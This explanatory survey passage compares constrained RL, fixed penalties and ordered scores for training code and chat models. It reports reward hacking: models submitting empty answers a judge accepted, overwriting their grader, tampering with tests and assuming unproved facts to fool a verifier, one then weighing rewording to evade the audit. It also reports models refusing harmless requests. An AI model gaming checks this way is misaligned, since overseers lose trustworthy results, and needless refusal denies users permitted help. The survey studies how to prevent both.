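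Reinforcement learning can quickly train a model to exploit a checker's mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged answers to maths problems as right or wrong. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers, and the habit of giving them was established within about 170 steps.

Empty programs also lower the measured vulnerability rate. If a model writes 50 empty programs and 50 working ones, 4 of them vulnerable, the overall rate is 4%, which meets a 5% limit, but the rate among working programs is 8%. To limit the rate among working programs, the designer can assign a cost of 0.95 to a working program with a vulnerability, −0.05 to a working program without one, and 0 to anything that fails its tests, and require the average cost to be at most zero. Adding empty programs then doesn't change whether the model meets the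 limit. The negative cost is an exception to the earlier advice that secure code should cost exactly zero. It lets 19 secure working programs offset one vulnerable one, which corresponds to a 5% rate.

### Limiting detected reward hacking

If a designer can detect when a model exploits the checker, the amount of detected exploitation can be a cost too. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IR³* on chat models that had learned bad habits, such as padding their answers or refusing harmless requests, from an imperfect reward model.

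They first trained a network to explain how the model's answers had changed during training, which gave them an estimate of the reward the model had learned to pursue. They split this estimate into many small features and picked out those that were unusually strong in known examples of exploitation. One of their four methods then maximises the rest of the reward while limiting the average contribution of these features. They typically set the limit at 10% to 20% of the contribution's starting level and updated the multiplier with the ordinary rule.

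| Training | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| fixed penalty on suspect features | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| limit with adjustable multiplier | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The constraint worked, but no better than a fixed penalty on the same features. Its main benefit was that nobody had to tune the penalty's strength.

Beigi and colleagues describe the limit as a guarantee on hacking once training has converged, but the guarantee covers only what the detector measures. The detector needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of each habit, so it cannot be relied on to catch kinds of exploitation that nobody has seen yet. By the error formula, if a detector for tampering with tests catches half the cases and has no false alarms, a 2% limit on detected tampering permits an actual rate of 4%, and training encourages the model to tamper in ways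 the detector misses.

Where possible, it is better to prevent the model from tampering with the checker than to penalize it for doing so. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its real pass rate was 1.2%. Keeping the tests and the scanner where the model cannot write to them prevents this without a Lagrange multiplier.

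### Which remedies work

Calibration has the best evidence so far, although that evidence comes from Han's image model and not from code. It needs recent labels because the bias can change during training. In Han's runs, the refusal bias stayed between 14 and 18 points, but the harm bias changed as the model learned, so Han labelled answers from all stages of a training run. In a later run with the resulting calibration map, the corrected averages stayed within 3 points of the labelled rates from step 20. The runs lasted only 80 steps, and a 3-point error, though tolerable for a 10% limit, is far too large for a 1% limit.

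A team could regularly label a random sample of the current model's programs as safe or vulnerable, including those the scanner didn't flag. If 5% of programs are vulnerable, an estimate from 200 labels would typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points. This would reveal a scanner that misses half the vulnerabilities, but not a small drift.

The labels also reflect the labeller's own standards. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experts to judge the same 50 programs. One considered 30 of them secure and the other only 17, so a limit calibrated to the first expert would be much looser than one calibrated to the second. Han found that changing the labeller mattered less. A map fitted to another model's labels gave 6.6% harmful answers instead of 6.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

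Testing the finished model with a checker not used in training shows whether the gains are real. In 10 of the 12 RiskyPy comparisons, such a checker did not confirm them. The second checker should work differently from the first. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) treats CodeQL's results as an approximation and adds a benchmark that also uses SonarQube, another static analyser. This guards against errors specific to one tool, but not against flaws that can't be detected from code patterns. Different checkers can also overlap, as Semgrep and Bandit do in sharing rules for some of the most common patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

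Security tests that attack the program are more independent, provided the program also has to pass its ordinary tests. Han's results show how much the choice of final checker can affect the measured harm rate. The main judge, which was given only the text, classified 7.1% of one calibrated model's answers as harmful, while a judge that was also given the images classified 12.6% as harmful. Calibration lowered the rate under both judges, so the comparison between methods was more reliable than either rate. But a team that has promised users a particular rate needs an accurate measurement of it.

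**A limit on over-caution.** A model can satisfy a safety limit by refusing every request, so training also needs something that discourages refusals. When Han instructed the untrained model to decline harmful requests, harmful answers fell to 5.0%, but the model refused 25% of harmless requests in the main test. The calibrated model refused 4%. Its refusal limit does not explain the lower rate, because the refusal multiplier was at zero by the end of training. The reward for helpful answers was apparently enough. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a badly measured limit on refusals does harm. Removing the uncorrected refusal limit helped somewhat, but calibrating both costs worked better, with 6.1% harmful answers instead of 9.1%.

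For code, the minimum test pass rate suggested earlier is a natural guard against over-caution. DeepSeek's BaxBench programs failed 34% of the time without scanner warnings and 52% with them, so a 35% limit on failures would have ruled out adding the warnings. Tests also measure over-caution more directly than a scorer's estimate of refusals, although they can miss a program that rejects unusual but valid input.

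Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings from rules that conflict with the task before the model sees them. The cost function should exclude the same warnings, because a Lagrange multiplier would influence the model much more strongly than a warning in a prompt.

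## What constrained training has achieved on code

Few researchers have trained a code-writing model under an explicit cost limit. Of three studies from 2026, one limits vulnerabilities, another the questions a model asks its user, and the third an agent's use of tokens and tools. The vulnerability study reports large improvements but gives little evidence that constrained training caused them.

### How SafeCodeRL works

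*SafeCodeRL*, published in the journal *Sensors* in June 2026, uses five agents to write software for sensors and connected devices. A planner splits the request into subtasks, and a coder writes the program. A security agent scans the program with CodeQL and filters the warnings, while a test agent runs it in an isolated container. A critic combines the results into a reward and written feedback, and decides which agent acts next. The coder can revise the program for up to four rounds.

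Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the coder to solve ordinary programming tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval and APPS.
2. PPO trains the coder inside the five-agent loop, with a multiplier on the security cost.
3. The critic learns from the most successful sessions which agent to call next.

The test results are worth up to 2 points: 0.2 for code that parses, 0.3 for running without a crash, up to 0.5 for the share of tests passed, and 1 for passing all of them. The multiplier started at 0.1 and ended at about 0.18 across five training runs. At that value, a high-severity flaw such as SQL injection lowers the score by 0.36 points. A program with this flaw that passes all ten tests scores 1.82, compared with 1.13 for a secure program that passes nine.

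*SafeCodeRL* also has a shield, which rejects programs containing banned patterns before they run and makes the coder try again. The banned patterns include SQL commands built by joining strings and calls that run shell commands. In the experiments, the shield blocked 1,420 attempts, of which 46.5% involved SQL injection, 31.0% path traversal and 22.5% command injection.

The table compares the system with the same models used alone and with AgentCoder, a multi-agent system that has no security constraint. SecurityEval is a set of prompts that tend to lead models to write code with common security weaknesses.

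| System | HumanEval tasks solved | SWE-bench issues solved | Vulnerable programs on SecurityEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B alone | 62.4% | 3.1% | 42.5% |
| SafeCodeRL with Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 75.2% | 8.2% | 32.1% |
| SafeCodeRL with DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o alone | 85.1% | 8.7% | 29.8% |
| AgentCoder with GPT-4o | 90.2% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
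| SafeCodeRL with GPT-4o | 91.4% | 14.8% | 5.5% |

The scores in the HumanEval column warrant caution because the benchmark has only 164 tasks and the first training stage uses a filtered version of it. The researchers do not explain what they filtered out, so the coder may have trained on some of the tasks it was later tested on.

### How much of the improvement came from training

GPT-4o is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot update its weights with PPO. Its vulnerability rate still fell by 24.3 percentage points, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The scanner's reports, the critic's feedback and the shield can explain this drop without any training of GPT-4o, because they all operate while the system writes code.

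The results for Llama-3-8B also suggest that much of the drop in vulnerabilities came from revision. The plotted vulnerability rate starts at 42.5%, the same as for the untrained model alone, and falls to about 10% after two rounds of feedback. If PPO had taught the coder to avoid vulnerabilities, its first drafts should have been safer than the untrained model's. The plot may use the untrained model as its starting point, in which case it doesn't show how safe the trained coder's first drafts were.

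In a further study, the researchers ran the system on 25 device-software tasks without retraining any model. Llama-3-8B's vulnerability rate fell from 44.3% to 12.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 32.5% to 4.9%, nearly the same reductions as on SecurityEval. It is unclear whether these two models kept weights from the earlier training. With GPT-4o, 89.3% of the system's programs worked and were secure, compared with 79.7% of AgentCoder's. The difference was two or three tasks per run, but it was statistically significant over five runs.

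The vulnerability rate also varied with the critic. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the coder, the rate was 11.2% with Llama-3-8B as the critic, 4.6% with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8% with GPT-4o. Better feedback during revision could alone explain these differences, although the critic also supplies the training reward.

The main comparison includes no other model trained to write secure code. The researchers left out two methods for such training, SVEN and SafeCoder, because both need their own fine-tuning and do not fit the multi-agent test procedure. The results therefore cannot show whether constrained training works better than other security training.

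### The ablation

The most direct evidence about the multiplier comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Without any of the system's components, the model had a vulnerability rate of 34.5%.

| Version | SWE-bench issues solved | Vulnerable programs on SecurityEval |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| fixed weight instead of the multiplier | 12.8% | 17.5% |
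| no shield | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| no supervised fine-tuning | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| all-or-nothing test reward | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| three agents instead of five | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Replacing the multiplier with a fixed weight raised the vulnerability rate by 12.9 percentage points, more than any other change. But the paper does not report the fixed weight. If it was the multiplier's starting value of 0.1, the penalty for a high-severity flaw was 0.2, compared with 0.36 at the end of adaptive training. The experiment would then show that 0.1 was too low, and a fixed weight of 0.18 might have worked as well as the multiplier.

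Two other results favour the multiplier. The fixed-weight version also solved about 30 fewer of the 2,294 SWE-bench issues, which a low weight alone would not explain, since it should favour working code over security. Starting the multiplier at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 left the vulnerability rate between 4.4% and 4.9%, so the adaptive method did not depend on a carefully chosen starting value. However, the rate would also have stayed steady if feedback and the shield were preventing most of the vulnerabilities.

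Removing the shield more than doubled the vulnerability rate. This suggests that training left many dangerous patterns in place, because a model that had learned to avoid SQL injection and shell commands would have little need for a filter against them. The result would be clearer if the researchers had reported whether they removed the shield during training, testing or both.

### The scanner that guided the system also measured it

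In *SafeCodeRL*, the security agent's findings determine the training cost, guide the coder's revisions and provide the vulnerability rates in the results. The system can therefore keep revising a program until this scanner finds nothing wrong. AgentCoder and the other systems were scored with the same scanner but never received its warnings.

An independent test could give very different results. In Lunghi and colleagues' RiskyPy tests, an independent judge confirmed only 2 of the 12 improvements that the scanners had shown. *SafeCodeRL* runs some programs on hostile inputs, but only to check flaws that the scanner has already found, so it does not count any vulnerability that the scanner misses.

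It is also unclear how false alarms were filtered out. The main text describes the filter as a set of rules, but the appendix contains a prompt for a language model to do the filtering. If a language model chose which warnings to count, the measured rate could depend on which model was used.

Measuring PPO's contribution would require an independent security test of four versions of the system: trained and untrained weights, each with and without the feedback and shield. The results would show whether training makes the coder write safer code without the feedback and shield, and how much of that benefit remains with them.

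### A limit on clarifying questions

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) test the multiplier more cleanly in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, though they limit the burden on the user instead of vulnerabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write functions from descriptions that were ambiguous, contradictory or cut short. At each turn, the model either asks a question or submits code. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and answers from the full description.

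The reward is the share of hidden tests that the code passes. The cost is the number of questions, so a turn with three questions has a cost of 3 and the model gains nothing by combining them. The budget limits the average number of questions per problem.

In one problem, the description ends after "You need to return the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, got no useful information and submitted `0`. A trained model asked what the task was, found out that it had to round each number up before squaring it, and solved the problem.

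The researchers trained ten models at seven budgets from 0 to 2 questions, with two runs each at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. They trained on 303 problems and tested on 417 others, keeping all versions of each original task in the same group. The table gives the test results for the three budgets with two runs.

| Budget | Questions per problem | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 0.86 | 69.0% |
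| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

At a budget of 0.75, both models passed more tests than the untrained model and asked fewer questions. The improvement of 5.8 to 7.1 points is well above the 1.3-point difference between the two runs. At 0.5, the runs differed by 3.6 points, and neither model's score differed significantly from the untrained model's, though both asked about half as many questions.

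Much of the gain in accuracy comes from ordinary PPO. At budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 the multiplier stayed near zero, so these runs approximate an unconstrained control. They passed more tests than the untrained model, but did no better than the runs with a budget of 1.0. The better run at 0.75 produced slightly fewer questions than the better run at 1.0 and passed 1.7 percentage points fewer tests. Training with a budget of 0.75 therefore improves on the untrained model in both respects, but compared with training on a looser budget, it gives up some accuracy for fewer questions.

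The study tests only one constraint in practice. It also set a limit of four turns per problem, but no batch averaged more than 3.33 turns, so the multiplier for that limit stayed at zero. As the theory predicts, the question multiplier settled at a positive value for budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, was only sometimes positive at 1.0, and stayed near zero for larger budgets.

Tight budgets were harder to meet. The run with a budget of 0 never met it, as expected when a cost that can't be negative has a limit of zero. The run with a budget of 0.25 averaged exactly 0.25 questions on the validation problems but 0.417 in the test. One of the two runs at 1.0 also significantly exceeded its budget. At 0.75, one run averaged 0.78, but the excess was small enough to be due to chance.

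Several features of the training may explain these misses:

- Each multiplier update used only 32 attempts. The variation in the test results implies that an average over 32 attempts typically varies by about 0.11 questions, which is a lot when the budget is 0.25.
- PPO's update excluded the tokens with which the model chooses between asking and answering. Training changed that choice only indirectly, through weights that the model also uses to write the question or the code.
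- The model chose at random during training, in proportion to its probabilities, but always took the more probable option in the test.
- The researchers picked each final model from saved versions that met the budget on 52 validation problems. With so few problems, a version can pass by luck.

Rajput and Vogelstein argue that fixed penalties would need separate tuning for every budget, but they trained no models with fixed penalties. They also trained a separate model for each budget, and ten runs with ten fixed penalties would have produced a similar range of results. The multiplier's advantage is that a designer can choose the number of questions in advance and usually get close to it. These results support that advantage for budgets between 0.5 and 1.0.

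### Learned and fixed penalties side by side

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues compared multipliers directly with fixed penalties in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing Python over many turns. The prompt states a budget for turns, tokens or tool calls. The session continues if the agent exceeds the budget, so the agent can learn from exceeding it.

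All the methods used the same models, prompts, budgets and training procedure. The constrained methods limited how often the agent exceeded its budget, with a separate multiplier for each of six budget sizes. An agent therefore could not offset frequent violations of small budgets by staying within large ones.

The table shows how far, on average, each method fell short of the best method at each budget. The measure is the share of tasks solved within budget, averaged over six AppWorld experiments and two in a simple grid world.

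| Training reward | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| fixed penalty that grows with the excess | 14.0 points |
| multiplier on exceeding the budget | 7.5 points |
| fixed score of −1 for exceeding the budget | 6.0 points |
| no reward if the session exceeds the budget | 3.3 points |
| multiplier and growing penalty together | 2.9 points |

The multiplier alone did worse than two simple fixed rules, probably in part because it has no effect when all eight attempts at a task exceed the budget. The same is true when every program for a prompt is vulnerable. The growing penalty still favours attempts that exceed the budget by less, which may be why the combination worked much better than either part alone.

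The combination leads withholding the reward by only 0.4 points, and most comparisons use one training run per method, so their order could easily change. The measure also favours withholding the reward, because that rule directly rewards solving tasks within budget. The objective in a CMDP is instead to solve as many tasks as possible while exceeding the budget no more often than the limit allows. A fairer test of the multiplier would compare success among methods that met the same limit.

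The experiment could not guarantee that the agents met that limit either, because the researchers capped the multiplier so that a solved task over budget never scored below a failed task within budget. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, violations can stay above the limit. The cap makes sense when the limit is on turns or tokens, but a designer of secure code may well prefer a program that fails its tests to one that works but lets an attacker read the database.

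### What a convincing experiment would compare

None of these studies tests an adaptive multiplier against well-chosen fixed weights on code security. Such an experiment would train one open model on the same tasks, with the same tests and scanner, in four ways:

| Version | Weight on vulnerabilities | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| tests only | zero | how much ordinary training changes security |
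| tuned weight | the best of several fixed values on validation tasks | what a careful designer can achieve without a multiplier |
| matched weight | fixed at the adaptive run's final value | whether the adjustment itself matters |
| adaptive | a multiplier with a stated limit | whether training meets the limit |

*SafeCodeRL* lacks a control with a matched fixed weight. If this control does as well as the adaptive version, the multiplier's only benefit is finding a good weight. If it does worse, changing the weight during training also helps. With a KL penalty, theory suggests that the right fixed weight should lead to the same policy as the multiplier, so the multiplier's most likely benefit is reducing the search for that weight.

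*LACONIC* is a partial model for this comparison. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited the average length of answers to maths problems and compared their multiplier with several other methods, including one with a fixed length penalty. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, training with the multiplier produced 50.3% correct answers with an average of 2,462 tokens, while the fixed penalty produced 47.2% with 3,277. The fixed penalty came from another team's reward design, so the multiplier may not have been the only difference. A comparison on code should use the same cost in every version and test several fixed weights close to the adaptive run's final value, since a coarse search can miss a good one.

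The comparison should also give both methods the same compute. If the designer uses five training runs to try five fixed weights, the adaptive multiplier should get five runs for choosing its step size. Repeating the experiment with limits of 10%, 5% and 2% would test the multiplier's main practical advantage, because each new limit requires a new search for the fixed weight but may require only one adaptive run.

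The main test should use single drafts, with no scanner feedback, revisions or shield. It should measure security with attacks not used in training, and count the programs that both work and resist them. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with six kinds of security reward, suggests that checks that run the program can also reduce over-optimisation of other security rewards. If training includes such checks, the final test needs different ones.

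The test set also has to be large enough to detect differences between versions. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% vulnerability rate from a 10% rate, at the usual significance level, takes about 430 independent programs per version, and distinguishing 5% from 7% takes about 2,200. Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs with identical settings differed by 3.6 points in the clarifying-question study.

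Wu and colleagues have released the code, data and trained models for their secure-coding method, which uses a fixed reward. A team could build a practical first version of the experiment by adding a multiplier to that training procedure and testing every version with attacks instead of the vulnerability model that supplied the reward.

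## Fixed reward weights, penalties and ordered scores

A designer can also pursue safety without a multiplier by using one fixed scoring rule throughout training. The simplest is a weighted sum of terms. An exact penalty lowers the score only for the excess over a limit, while an ordered score ranks every output that breaks a rule below every output that doesn't.

### Fixed weights in two code studies

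Sijwali's SecureCodeRL trains a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on competition problems, using PPO and the reward

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

$R_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if Bandit finds nothing in the program and lower if it finds something. $R_{\text{func}}$ gives partial credit. It is 0.2 if the syntax is valid, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, plus up to 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. Partial credit suits these problems because about a quarter of the failed programs in Sijwali's benchmark printed nothing, and a pass-or-fail reward would score them the same as syntax errors. But the weights give 0.76 to a program that prints a wrong answer and has no Bandit findings, and only 0.60 to one that passes every test with the worst security score.

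The pilot test used 20 prompts per model and could not measure the effect of the security term, because Bandit found no problem in any output. The best PPO variant raised the share of programs with valid syntax from 45% to 60% and passed at least one test on one prompt. The other two variants fell to 15% and 25%. A CMDP would probably have made no difference on these problems. In a larger benchmark of untrained models, Sijwali's checks flagged at most 3.7% of any model's programs, so the models would have met a 5% limit before training.

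Wu and colleagues built 24,000 prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judges each program and is told which type of weakness to look for. On four detection benchmarks it caught 81% of vulnerable samples on average, and 59% of its warnings were correct. The reward includes no tests, since writing them for so many prompts would cost too much. It compares each program with the untrained model's answer instead:

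$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right format, $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 for a program judged secure and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures similarity of structure from 0 to 1. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1, −0.5 or −2. For a correctly formatted program, the formula gives these totals:

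| Length compared with the original | Judged secure | Judged vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| from 30% shorter to 50% longer | 6 to 8 | 2 |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| outside both ranges | −7 to −3 | −1 |

The product term discourages empty code, but it can also penalize a good repair. The path check lengthens the earlier `read_report` function from three lines to five, an increase of 67%. If the program contained only this function, the vulnerable version would score 2 and the secure version at most −3.

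The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over two security benchmarks. The last column is the average functionality score when insecure programs are scored as zero. SafeCoder and ProSec are earlier methods that fine-tune on examples or preferences.

| Training | Secure | Functionality | Secure and functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
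| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

A fixed reward therefore improved security with almost no loss of functionality. Yet 46% of the programs were still insecure, and the reward includes no target against which a designer could judge whether this is a failure. The hand-set terms were probably not the best either, because removing the structure term raised the combined score by 0.5 points, though it lowered functionality by 5.6.

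Fixed weights also don't protect against a faulty checker. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, all the trained models improved on their own training rewards, but those rewarded by a static analyser or a learned scorer did worse on held-out tests than those rewarded by attacks on the running program. The attack-based reward deducted points only when a fixed rule detected a violation during execution, and gave uncertain cases full marks. This avoids repeatedly penalising correct code but misses some vulnerabilities.

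### The best case for weights

Fixed weights need no second update rule, work with ordinary PPO and GRPO code, and keep the score from shifting while the model is learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, oppose using them for non-negotiable requirements but acknowledge that they are justified in convex problems. In such problems, the best constrained solution also optimises a weighted sum whose weights equal the right multipliers, and varying the weights traces the whole trade-off curve.

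Outside convex problems, minimising a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint can miss the solution. One example is to find the $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises the loss $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.1. The solution lies inside the range and has a loss of about 0.995, but the weighted sum is always smallest at one end of the range, whatever the weight.

This objection is weaker for language models, because they can randomise. Choosing $\pi/2$ one time in ten and 0 otherwise also meets the limit on average, with an average loss of only 0.9. Randomising removes the dents in the trade-off curve, and with a KL penalty, a well-tuned weight can produce a particular mixture, such as that of styles A and B.

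The main drawback of fixed penalties is that they need tuning. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half the weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. They add that a penalty weight that works for one task or model often fails on another.

A single score depends on how its rewards are normalised as well as on their weights. *CorrGRPO* (2026) combines seven rewards for Python code and changes only how GRPO normalises them. It reports more correct programs than GRPO and GDPO at every model size. It also plots a trade-off curve between correctness and efficiency, but the best points on the curve come from models of three different sizes, so it doesn't show how much a designer could trade one for the other by changing the weights.

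Ramirez and colleagues also object that weights make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a weight from 1.35 to 1 looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 10% to 14% visibly weakens the requirement, and anyone can test whether the model stays within the limit.

### Charging only for the excess

An exact penalty keeps the limit but replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed charge $\kappa$ on the excess:

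$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier measures how much reward each unit of excess can add, so a higher penalty per unit outweighs any gain from exceeding the limit. Below the limit, there is no penalty.

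In the example with styles A and B, the right multiplier is 0.8. For a model that can also write an empty program, the table compares a weight on every vulnerable program with a penalty on only the share of vulnerable programs above 10%.

| Strength | Weight on every vulnerable program | Charge on the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always A, 30% vulnerable | always A, 30% vulnerable |
| 2 | always B, 5% vulnerable | A for one program in five, 10% vulnerable |
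| 20 | writes nothing | A for one program in five, 10% vulnerable |

If the penalty weight on the excess is exactly 0.8, all policies that use A for at least a fifth of their programs get the same score, so the weight should be somewhat higher.

The designer only needs a number above the right multiplier, and the bound by Ding and colleagues gives one. With a pass-or-fail reward and the empty program as a fallback, the multiplier is at most $1/d$, where $d$ is the limit. A penalty above 10 is therefore always enough for a 10% limit, and a penalty above 100 for a 1% limit.

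The penalty needs its sharp corner at the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as one on the square of the excess, generally match the constrained problem only as their strength grows without bound. In the example, a squared penalty of strength 10 leaves the vulnerability rate at 14%, and one of strength 100 leaves it at 10.4%.

Very large charges make the model more cautious than the limit requires, because training relies on a noisy estimate of the rate. Suppose each batch has 100 programs and the charge is 20. The charge cancels the reward for using A more often if it applies in about one batch in 25, since 20/25 = 0.8. The measured rate exceeds 10% that often when the true rate is about 6%, so the model ends up near 6%. With a charge of 2, the true rate would be close to 10%.

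Zhang and colleagues warn of a related problem. Their method estimates the effect of each update from samples of the old policy, and the worst-case error in that estimate grows in proportion to the penalty weight $\kappa$. They therefore keep updates small with PPO's clipping and either raise $\kappa$ gradually or standardise the advantages so that one fixed value suits several tasks. The method earned more reward within the limits than PPO-Lagrangian and other methods, but the tasks involved simulated moving agents, not text.

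### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies this kind of fixed penalty to chat models and combines it with a new cost model. The cost model is trained on answers labeled safe or unsafe, rather than on comparisons between answers, and outputs the probability that an answer is harmful.

Under its theorem, if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\kappa \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ incurs a penalty of more than $R_{\max}$, so its total score is negative. A feasible policy incurs no penalty and scores at least zero, so it is better. This last step assumes that rewards are never negative, which the theorem does not require. If they range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the same argument needs a penalty twice as large.

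This guarantee is weaker than the exact-penalty result where both apply. For a pass-or-fail reward and a charge of 20, it permits an excess of up to 5 percentage points, while the excess is zero in the example with styles A and B. It also applies only to the best policy under the penalised objective, which training may not find. As the paper acknowledges, the guarantee covers only the average cost, so it does not rule out jailbreaks.

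The listed training settings include a penalty weight of 20 and limits of −0.4 and −0.5 on a probability, which can't be negative. If the experiments used these values, every policy exceeded the limit, so the penalty always applied and the method was equivalent to putting a fixed weight of 20 on the cost. This reading fits the result with a penalty weight of 30, where all the plotted answers were safe but many became much less helpful. A fixed weight would have this effect, whereas an exact penalty stops applying once the average cost is within the limit, apart from the effect of noise.

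The paper tests the cost model and the objective separately. It reports the share of answers that human judges rated both safe and helpful, on its own prompts and on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak prompts.

| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 59.2% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed charge | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| new | multiplier | 65.6% | 64.5% |
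| new | fixed charge | 90.3% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with both cost models, so a strong fixed penalty can work as well as a multiplier in practice. The comparison doesn't show which approach better meets a given limit, because the limit used with the fixed penalty may have been one that no policy could meet.

### Ordered scores and the integrity audit

Some violations should never be worth committing, whatever the reward. An ordered score gives each kind of outcome its own range of values, with gaps wide enough that partial credit cannot raise a forbidden outcome's score above a permitted one's.

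Ma and colleagues designed such a score for writing Dafny programs with proofs. A verifier splits a specification into proof obligations, which are separate facts that it has to establish. Each belongs to a category $c$, such as postconditions (what must hold when the function returns) or safety (for example, staying within an array). If a category has $N_c$ obligations and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures, the obligation ratio is

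$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

with sums over the categories that occur in the task. For code generation, the weight $w_c$ is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for loop invariants and termination. The environment fixes the counts $N_c$ before the model starts, so the model cannot improve its ratio by adding trivial facts and proving them.

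An integrity audit then checks whether the proof is genuine. It compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, ignoring differences in layout. It also searches for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as unchecked assumptions. The score is

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{specification altered}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof check failed}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified and audit passed}]$$

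where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attempt that ends without any submission receives −1.5. Together these values create the following ranking:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| no submission | −1.5 |
| something assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

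Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program satisfies all but one postcondition. Its ratio is $(0.75 + 0.5)/1.5 \approx 0.83$. The score drops to at most 0 if the model deletes the postcondition it could not prove, and to at most −2 if it tells the verifier to assume that postcondition.

The bonus of 2 keeps the model from settling for partial credit. When Chen and colleagues trained models to repair programs, rewarding the exact share of passed tests taught the models to keep producing partly correct code. Without the score for not submitting, the model increasingly often submitted nothing during the first twenty training steps, because most early attempts scored near zero anyway.

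### What the ordered score achieved

Ma and colleagues compared their reward with a pass-or-fail reward and with supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs. All three methods started from the same 35-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks on which the final program passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Proof annotations only | Code and proof |
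|---|---|---|
| none | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| graded, ordered reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The difference between 71.0% with the pass-or-fail reward and 93.5% with the graded reward shows the value of graded feedback. When all eight attempts fail, GRPO learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, but the obligation ratio still separates better attempts from worse ones. In the pass-or-fail run, the second model, which rewrites proof annotations, was also trained on pass-or-fail rewards. This explains only part of the gap, because the graded reward reached 88.7% without a second model.

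The experiment doesn't compare an ordered score with a CMDP, because no run had a cost limit. It doesn't isolate the value of the ordering either, because the pass-or-fail reward also required a sound proof. Cheating therefore earned nothing in either run.

Other results suggest that the audit mattered. In one logged attempt, no correct solution existed, so the model relied on an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted the whole submission. The audit replaced what would have been a full bonus with the penalty of 3. The model's output on the next turn included reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass. By the end of training, audit failures were close to zero on DafnyBench and made up 0.4% of submissions on SWE-Proof code generation, which uses specifications from real software projects.

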